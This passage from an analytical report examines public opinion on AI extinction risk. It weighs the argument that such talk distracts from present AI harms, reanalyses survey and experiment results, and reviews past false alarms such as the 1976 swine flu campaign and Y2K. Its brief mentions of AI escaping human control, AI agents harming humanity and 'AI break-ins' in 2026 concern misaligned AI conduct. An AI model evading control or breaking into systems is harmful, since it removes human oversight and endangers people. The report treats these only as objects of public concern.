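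The strongest version of the distraction argument rests on the limited space, time and money of newspapers, parliaments and funding bodies, not on how much individuals can worry. Talk of extinction uses some of these resources, and at least part of that share would otherwise have gone to people whom AI is harming now, such as those wrongly accused of fraud by welfare software. These people often have much less influence over what gets discussed than the executives and scientists who warn of extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* extends this argument to poorer countries, whose people may suffer from disinformation while richer countries discuss the end of the world.

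Critics therefore need to show that present harms would have received more attention if people had talked less about extinction. Showing that extinction takes up a large share of the discussion isn't enough. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it then spends three of the ten on extinction, present harms lose three hearings. But if alarm about extinction leads it to hold 16 hearings, five of them about extinction, present harms get 11, one more than before, even though their share falls from 100% to 69%.

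Defenders of work on extinction think the second case is closer to the truth. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replies to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Swoboda and colleagues add that warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI today, and that rules against present harms may also make a catastrophe less likely. For example, a law that lets independent inspectors examine AI systems could help them find both biased decisions and dangerous abilities.

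Reducing the present harms of AI and keeping it under human control don't always require the same work, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. Removing biased and abusive text from the data used to train a system could reduce harm now, but would do little about a system that escapes human control. A laboratory or regulator with few specialists would have to choose between the two kinds of work.

Some critics also say that companies promote fear of extinction to make their products seem powerful and to keep regulators busy with the future. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down their risks, and because a company that frightens politicians may get stricter rules sooner. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler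 explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among those who wanted to concentrate on present problems. His position would be surprising if companies gained from talk of extinction, though different companies may have different interests. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the team was not neutral either.

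### Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether news about AI causing extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

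Participants in three of the groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's described dangers AI poses today, and the third's described its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in a similar tone.

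Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely it was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They later realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions in Study 2 and asked all three in Study 3.

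The next table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions. Even if none of the effects were real, we would expect three or four to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The last column gives *P* values adjusted for this, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
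| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
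| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause it. Six of their seven ratings of immediate risks also rose, although only one rise was significant after the adjustment. If concern about extinction had distracted them from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception was the rated impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and only just missed significance. Only this result looks like distraction, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large drop is therefore unlikely among Americans, but a small one remains possible. Study 3 also had no British participants, and its participants rated all the statements, while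 those in Study 2 each rated only one of each kind. We can't tell from the studies whether either change affected the result.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about immediate harms, but the ratings measure how likely and severe people think the harms are, not how much they worry about them or which they would prioritize. Immediate harms are also already happening, so it is unsurprising that people find them more likely. In some of the studies, the researchers asked people to rank risks or support a petition for responsible AI, but their published test of the distraction argument relies on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

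In the experiments, as in the pandemic surveys, a new fear did not replace an older concern. The experiments also share a weakness with those surveys, because every participant had to think about immediate harms to rate them. In ordinary life, someone who spends ten minutes reading an article about extinction might never read the one about welfare software. Reading five headlines once may also affect people differently from seeing such stories every week for years.

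### Newspaper space, laws and funding

The strongest version of the distraction argument is about institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, says Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to public agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

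Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that politicians had neglected present harms and found few. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because it ignored the dangers of smaller models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The British government's 2023 AI summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits give little time to local air pollution.

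These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda while people were talking about extinction, but not how much more politicians might have done about those harms otherwise. Some of the examples are also out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Neither event shows that fear of extinction displaced anything, but a few laws from one or two years are a weak basis for a general claim in either direction.

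Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. He found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding. This rules out a collapse in interest in AI's present harms. But ChatGPT made millions of people curious about AI in general, so interest in those harms might have grown faster if people had heard less about extinction.

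Researchers could measure displacement directly. Suppose that a newspaper publishes *X* more articles on AI extinction than usual in a given period. If *E* is the number of articles on present harms that it would otherwise have published and *A* is the number it did publish, the rate of displacement is

(*E* − *A*) / *X*.

If the newspaper published 40 extra articles on extinction and 90 articles on present harms instead of the expected 100, the rate would be 25%, or one article on present harms displaced for every four extra articles on extinction. If it published 110 articles on present harms, the rate would be −25%, meaning that coverage of both subjects had increased together. Researchers could do the same calculation for parliamentary hearings or research grants.

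*E* is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the newspaper would otherwise have published. Extrapolating the trend from before ChatGPT would give too low a figure, since its release raised interest in every AI topic. A better approach would be to take the weeks around a sudden event that concerned only extinction, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023, and compare newspapers that covered it heavily with similar ones that hardly mentioned it.

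Displacement may also differ between institutions. A parliament can't easily add days to its calendar, so a debate on extinction is likely to replace another debate, though not necessarily one about AI. Researchers can also change subjects, as some apparently did in 2020 when they moved from other catastrophic risks to COVID-19. It is harder to tell what a donation displaces. A donor who gives $1 million to prevent extinction by AI might otherwise have given it to pandemic research or kept it, in which case people harmed by welfare software lose nothing. But if a foundation has already set aside $1 million for problems with AI, every grant for work on extinction leaves less for helping those people.

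## How do people rank AI against climate change, nuclear war and pandemics?

When pollsters ask about several threats to humanity at once, fewer people usually choose AI than nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and YouGov (2025) asked them to pick up to three from a list of 11. *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* (El Baz and Park, 2023) analyses a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in 2023, and Rethink Priorities (2024) published a survey of the British public.

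| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | How concerned are you that each of these nine things will cause "the end of the human race on Earth"? | Nuclear weapons 66%, pandemic 53%, climate change 52%, AI 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | Which one of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | Nuclear war 42%, AI 4% |
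| El Baz and Park, September 2023 | 3,242 US adults | Which of these five threats to humanity concerns you most? | Nuclear war 37%, climate change 30%, pandemic 16%, AI 14% |
| Rethink Priorities, published 2024 | British public | What might cause human extinction? (answered in people's own words) | Climate change 58%, AI 9% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these 11 things are likeliest to wipe out humanity? (up to three answers) | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, pandemic 26%, AI 16% |

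In 2018, before ChatGPT was released, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about 15 global risks, including AI. Their questionnaire, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, defines a global risk as something that could have "a significant negative impact for at least 10 percent of the world's population". A deep recession could meet that definition, so the results are weak evidence of how much people fear extinction.

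### From 4% to 46%

The lowest and highest figures for AI in the table, 4% from Rethink Priorities and 46% from YouGov, both date from 2023, so a change in public opinion can't explain much of the gap. The wording could explain part of it, since Rethink Priorities asked what was likely and YouGov asked what concerned people. But YouGov also asked about likelihood, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In another 2023 poll, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 17% included AI. The 4%, 44% and 17% results all come from American polls that asked about likelihood in the same year.

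| How people could answer | Nuclear war or weapons | AI | AI's figure as a share of the nuclear figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each cause separately | 70% | 44% | 63% |
| Choose up to three causes | 55% | 17% | 31% |
| Choose one cause | 42% | 4% | 10% |

AI seemed less important when people could choose fewer causes. The samples and lists of causes also differed, but we'd expect this pattern if many people see AI as a real danger and few see it as the main one.

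The number of answers a poll allows can mislead us about how seriously people take AI. Suppose all 100 residents of one town think nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction and AI the second most likely. In another town of 100, ten residents think AI is the most likely cause, while the other 90 think AI could never cause extinction. If people can choose only one cause, 0% of the first town and 10% of the second choose AI. If they can choose three, the figures are 100% and 10%. A pollster who asked only the first question would conclude that the second town took AI more seriously.

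Separate ratings have the opposite weakness, because people can say they are concerned about every danger. In April 2023 a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, but in 2025 only 2% put aliens among the three most likely causes. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. A figure such as 46% therefore includes many people who are only mildly concerned about AI.

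People can also rate two outcomes as likely even when they are hard to reconcile. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans, reported by Android Central, most thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since the two shares add up to more than 111%, at least one respondent in ten must have called both likely. AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but some of these respondents were probably just agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

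### Does naming a danger create concern?

In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nine possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine. YouGov compares this with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake students made when they judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

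Other changes to the questions made little difference. YouGov had first asked about AI and extinction earlier that month, in a poll of 20,810 people. Critics objected that YouGov had just told respondents about an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov therefore asked about the letter later, added the other eight causes, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was 57% when YouGov gave no arguments, 61% when it gave the case for a pause, and 60% when it gave both sides.

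AI's rank also depends on which dangers a poll lists. The Chicago Council's list had five threats, while YouGov's 2025 list had 11, including a zombie apocalypse and the death of the bees. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. The list matters most when people can choose only one danger, because every extra option can take votes from the others. AI's percentage on a list of five then isn't comparable with its percentage on a list of 11.

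Pollsters face a similar problem when people answer in their own words. For the British survey, Rethink Priorities used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, and then people checked the results. One category covered nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and another covered war in general, so someone who wrote "World War Three" and meant a nuclear war would have been counted under war. Climate change had a single category, but it excluded answers that mentioned only droughts or hurricanes. The 9% for AI is less vulnerable to this problem, but it measures what came to mind, and people who didn't mention AI might have rated it as a serious danger if asked.

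Some dangers also overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the resulting pandemic would be both an AI disaster and a pandemic, but a poll that allows only one answer makes people choose between the two. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents, systems that act on their own, doing so. 52% were more concerned about people using AI, and 33% about AI agents. Many who fear AI may therefore be thinking of it as a new way to cause familiar disasters.

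People's concern about a danger can also differ from how likely they think it is. In the April 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Believers who expect God to end the world may welcome it, as the study of American beliefs about the apocalypse also suggests. For AI the two figures were almost equal, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern.

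### Has fear of extinction by AI grown?

YouGov's later polls don't show a steady rise in concern about AI. According to MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans in late 2024 were concerned that AI would end the human race, ten points fewer than in April 2023. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, which should include AI, 41% were concerned. The April 2023 poll came soon after the open letter and only months after the release of ChatGPT, so a temporary peak would fit the cycles of attention described earlier. The share who put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction went from 17% in 2023 to 16% in August 2025, a change well within the margin of error.

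The September 2026 figure is much higher. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The poll came after the AI break-ins of that summer, so some of the rise since early 2026 is probably real.

However, subtracting 46% from 73% does not measure the rise, because YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end of the human race and Quinnipiac asked whether it could potentially threaten human survival. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe could sensibly answer no to YouGov and yes to Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, so the events of the summer either raised only the fear of catastrophe or had less effect than the 73% suggests. A pollster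 could settle this by repeating the 2023 question word for word.

Quinnipiac's poll didn't ask about nuclear war, climate change or pandemics, so its 73% figure can't show that AI has overtaken them as a concern. In April 2023, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, even with the stricter wording. That share might have been higher with Quinnipiac's wording.

The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 compares AI's possible harms with each other. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the country's workers. Loss of control has become a mainstream worry, but it has not replaced worry about jobs. A truck driver told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned the film *The Terminator*.

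### Chapman's list of fears

In the autumn of 2026, some headlines claimed that Americans were more afraid of AI than of climate change. They were based on Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which asked 1,221 adults in April how afraid they were of a long list of things. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) lists corrupt government officials first, as they are every year, and another world war second. AI harming the political process was third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and AI hurting the economy was seventh, with 49.7%. Both ranked above climate change.

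Neither question is about extinction. Someone worried about fake videos at election time would answer yes to the first without believing that AI could kill anybody. The two questions also don't appear in the lists of fears from the previous two years, so we can't tell from their high rank in 2026 whether the fears had grown.

Chapman University asked one of its AI questions in more than one year. The table compares the answers with those about climate change, using *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

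| Afraid or very afraid of | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Climate change affecting where they live | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Biological warfare | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| Catching seasonal flu | 16.8% | 19.3% |

More people feared AI at work than climate change in both years, and both fears grew by two or three points. In 2026, however, AI replacing workers ranked just behind climate change. So on the one AI question that Chapman has asked for several years, AI seems to have fallen behind climate change in the same year that headlines said it had moved ahead. A change in the wording of the climate question could also explain this, and a lower rank doesn't mean that fewer people were afraid.

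AI's rank relative to infectious disease depends on whether the pollster asks about a deliberate attack, a future pandemic or a familiar illness. In the same lists, over half of Americans feared biological warfare, but in 2024 only 20.5% feared catching COVID-19.

### Do Republicans or Democrats fear AI more?

Whether Republicans or Democrats seem more worried about AI depends on how the question is asked. In the Chicago Council's survey, where people could choose only one threat, 22% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats chose AI. In YouGov's 2025 poll, which allowed three choices, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats did. But when YouGov asked separately in early 2026 about technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

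Climate change probably explains much of this. Half of the Democrats in the Chicago Council's survey chose it as the most concerning threat, compared with 9% of Republicans, and nobody who chose it could also choose AI. Suppose that these people had to pick again from the other four threats, and that they divided their choices as the rest of their party did. AI would then get

7 / (100 − 50) = 14%

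of Democrats and

22 / (100 − 9) ≈ 24%

of Republicans. The gap would shrink from 15 points to ten. The rest could come from other differences between the parties, or from something that changed between 2023 and 2026, when AI became a political issue under a Republican president who opposed slowing it down.

A national ranking combines two very different party rankings. In August 2025, Democrats put climate change and nuclear war at 56% each, followed by pandemics at 35% and AI at 12%. Republicans put nuclear war at 55%, asteroids at 25%, pandemics at 19%, AI at 18% and climate change at 12%. Republicans therefore already ranked AI above climate change, and Americans as a whole worried more about climate change mainly because Democrats did.

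Democrats and Republicans also disagree about disease. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025) reports that Democrats were 26 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to the country, and 54 points more likely to say the same of climate change. Nuclear war is the exception in YouGov's 2025 poll, where the parties differed by one point.

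### Young and old

In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 60% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults were also more concerned about extinction in general, by 62% to 29%, and the gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions, so most of it isn't specific to AI. There was no gap for nuclear weapons and world war, perhaps because older people remember the Cold War, though YouGov didn't test any explanation.

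The order of the dangers also differs by age. In August 2025, 21% of adults under 30 put AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, which placed it third, just ahead of pandemics at 20%. Among people aged 65 and over, 31% chose pandemics and 11% chose AI, which came seventh, behind earthquakes and the bees. The younger group had only 293 people and the older one 216, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

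In 2023, 63% of people who used AI somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used it. This may reflect young people using AI more, but in 2024 concern was also higher than average (49%) among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. But in Chapman's 2026 survey, frequent users were less afraid. Both results could be right, since a person can find chatbots harmless at work and still worry about what a much more powerful system might do.

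### Outside the United States

Most of the surveys that compare AI with other catastrophes are American, so they may not reflect opinion elsewhere. Climate change worries Americans less than people in most other rich countries. In Pew's 2025 surveys of 16 high-income countries, a median of 66% called it a major threat to their country, compared with 51% in the United States. Where concern about the climate is higher, fewer people are likely to choose AI if they can pick only one danger, even if they fear AI just as much.

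The British results fit this. Britons, who had to think of the dangers themselves, named climate change more than six times as often as AI, whereas Americans who chose from YouGov's list in 2025 picked climate change about twice as often as AI. The comparison is rough because the two groups were asked in different ways.

More recent British figures measure fear of AI without comparing it with other dangers. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it and 24% thought it was good for humanity. The German survey described earlier also did not compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics.

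Pew's list of major threats covers false information online, terrorism, the global economy, climate change and infectious diseases, but not AI. Seven in ten Americans called false information a major threat in 2025, a larger share than for any other item. Some of them may have been thinking of AI-generated fakes, which had no separate item on the list.

### Why did some people reject the 2023 statement?

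The one-sentence statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters have since asked several groups about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) compiles some of the results.

| Group | Number of people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
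| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| People at the Harvard event, beforehand | 89 | 93% |
| The same people afterwards | 89 | 96% |

YouGov ran the 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute. The people at the event had chosen to attend, so it isn't surprising that nearly all of them agreed, but the share who strongly agreed still rose from 73% to 85%. The gap between the voters and the undergraduates is harder to interpret. The students answered a year later and were much younger than the average voter. Their age should have made them more worried if the age pattern in the YouGov polls held at Harvard.

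Agreeing with the statement doesn't mean ranking AI as highly as nuclear war. The wording allows any number of global priorities, so a person could agree and still rank AI a distant third. The statement also mentions two dangers that almost everyone takes seriously, which may have made it easier to accept.

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the same statement, and asked those who disagreed why. Elsey and Moss found that 36% of those who disagreed put other problems first. These people were rejecting AI's place in the ranking, and some may still have thought the danger was real, so we can't assume that everyone who rejects the statement dismisses the risk. Their answer also shows that some people think priorities compete, even though the studies of COVID-19 found little sign that worries compete.

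Elsey and Moss estimated that most American adults in 2023 did not actively worry about AI's negative effects, although the public favoured regulating it.

### Fear and voting

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for *The Argument*, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

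About 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and put it in their top two voting issues. That is about 7% of everyone who expected extinction (2/27). Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two (4/73). These figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages, but expecting AI to end humanity made hardly any difference to whether people treated it as a voting issue.

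The claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Each could name only two issues, and someone who cannot pay the rent may name the cost of living and health care while caring a great deal about AI. The question also gave no date for extinction, so people may expect it long after the next election. And "likely" is vague. In an earlier study, the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, so some people who call extinction likely may not mean that its chance is above 50%.

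Voters may also see no way to act on the fear, since many trust neither main party on AI and they can't vote for a position that no party represents. Their support for particular policies is much stronger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

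Jain thinks that AI remains a theoretical danger to most voters because they don't see its effects in their own lives. YouGov (2026) found some support for this in a poll of 1,099 Americans that spring. While 46% expected AI to affect society negatively, only 28% expected the same for their own lives. 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. YouGov found a similar gap for climate change, which a quarter of Americans thought likely to cause human extinction but few expected to harm them greatly.

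That quarter is close to the 27% in *The Argument*'s poll who said the same of AI. AI and climate change can therefore look equally threatening when pollsters ask about each separately, although twice as many people choose climate change when both are on a list. The two polls had different samples, so the similarity may be partly chance.

Jain expects opinion to change quickly if the danger becomes real to people. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the national right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republican candidates became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. He also notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. But abortion, unlike AI, had been a leading political issue for decades, with the two parties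 on opposite sides. Jain's poll was finished before the break-ins of July 2026, so asking voters again for their top two issues would be a first test of his prediction.

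## Judged by past cases and expert forecasts, do people err towards alarm or neglect?

Once a feared date has passed or an epidemic has arrived, people can compare the earlier alarm with what happened. Past cases include both needless alarm and harmful neglect, but nobody has counted them in a way that shows which is more common. For future dangers, the best available standard is the forecasts of people who have studied them, and those people disagree widely.

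### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a possible danger before scientists have proved that it exists. Critics say this leads to a lot of pointless regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases that somebody had called regulatory false alarms and concluded that four of them were. They counted a case only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

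| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

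All four genuine false alarms were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture wanted more corn planted because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had in 1970. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that saccharin does not cause bladder cancer in people. Regulators also held back the use of radiation to kill bacteria in food, although reviews found the food safe to eat.

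Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, but their count can't show this. Of 88 alleged false alarms, four met their strict definition. Most of the 88 came from four publications, so the list leaves out any false alarm that critics of regulation overlooked. The share of complaints that met the definition may also differ greatly from the share of all precautionary rules that were unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner had no similar count of neglected dangers for comparison. The agency's first volume on the subject contained only cases in which authorities had ignored warnings.

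The proportion of false alarms also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real risks or false alarms, four were false alarms. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The 88 cases first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. That year, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that a risk could count as "real" under their criteria even if nobody had demonstrated any harm.

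Their definition also excludes public alarm that governments resisted. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case doesn't count as a regulatory false alarm, even though many parents clearly overestimated the danger.

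People can also exaggerate a real danger. Hansen and Tickner class Love Canal as a real risk, while Kuran and Sunstein use it as their main example of excessive alarm. Both could be right if the chemical dump was dangerous, but less so than its neighbours believed.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

A false alarm can still lead to a reasonable decision. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million Americans.

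The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the campaign. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of those patients had died. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

Whether the campaign was worth starting depends on what people knew at the time. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. Suppose the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss. The planned spending would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above

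135 / (0.5 × 3,900) ≈ 7%.

This leaves out the vaccine's side effects, but scientists had reason to put the chance well above 7% because, as far as they knew, every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision isn't obviously wrong.

The way officials reached the decision is easier to criticise. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this, though a few members apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. Researchers in England then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four had even minor symptoms. Storing the vaccine would have delayed protection, but it would have given officials time to use evidence like this.

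### The year-2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that this would cause power cuts and bank failures. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided there had never been much danger.

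Programmers had found and repaired real faults, however, and some of the faults they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, and so misstated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The best evidence of overreaction is that countries which did much less to prepare, such as Italy, also had few problems. But they could use repairs that software companies had developed for other customers, and some relied less on computers. The danger was real, but some of the spending was probably unnecessary, especially on systems that people could have repaired after a failure.

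Successful prevention looks like a false alarm because in both cases nothing happens. Suppose experts give 100 warnings, of which 50 are about real dangers, and prevention stops 90% of those. The public sees five disasters and

50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95

warnings after which nothing happened. Only 50 of those 95 were false. If prevention had stopped just half of the real dangers, there would have been 25 disasters and 75 quiet outcomes. The experts would then have looked more reliable, although their warnings were the same and more people had suffered.

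Investigators can sometimes tell a false alarm from a disaster that precautions prevented by looking for faults that people found in time, or by checking what happened in similar places that took no precautions. Neither method works for a catastrophe that would affect the whole world at once and whose causes nobody has yet seen at work.

### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Governments had far more evidence about pandemics than about most new dangers, because influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-spreading respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not prepared. COVID-19 appeared a few months later. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and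 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

Officials rated the danger of a pandemic highly but still prepared poorly, so a low estimate of its probability does not explain the neglect. Britain's government had long listed pandemic influenza among the most serious risks to the country, but an official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. The United States had used up many of the masks in its national stockpile in 2009 and had not fully replaced them.

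Governments knew about gaps in their defences before COVID-19 and left them open. That is stronger evidence of neglect than the pandemic itself, whose arrival doesn't prove neglect any more than the missing epidemic of 1976 proves overreaction. The influenza pandemic of 2009 may have contributed by making it harder to ask for money to prepare for the next one. It was milder than many had feared, European governments were left with large amounts of unused vaccine, and politicians accused the World Health Organization of causing a needless scare.

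The year-2000 problem had a fixed date and a known cause, and a company that ignored it would suffer when its own systems failed. No one knows when the next pandemic will come, and much of the benefit of preparing for it goes to other people. These differences could explain why people prepared so thoroughly for the year-2000 problem and so little for pandemics, though two cases can't establish that. Most far-future technological risks are more like pandemics in these respects, but they lack a comparable record of past events.

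### What forecasters said in 2022

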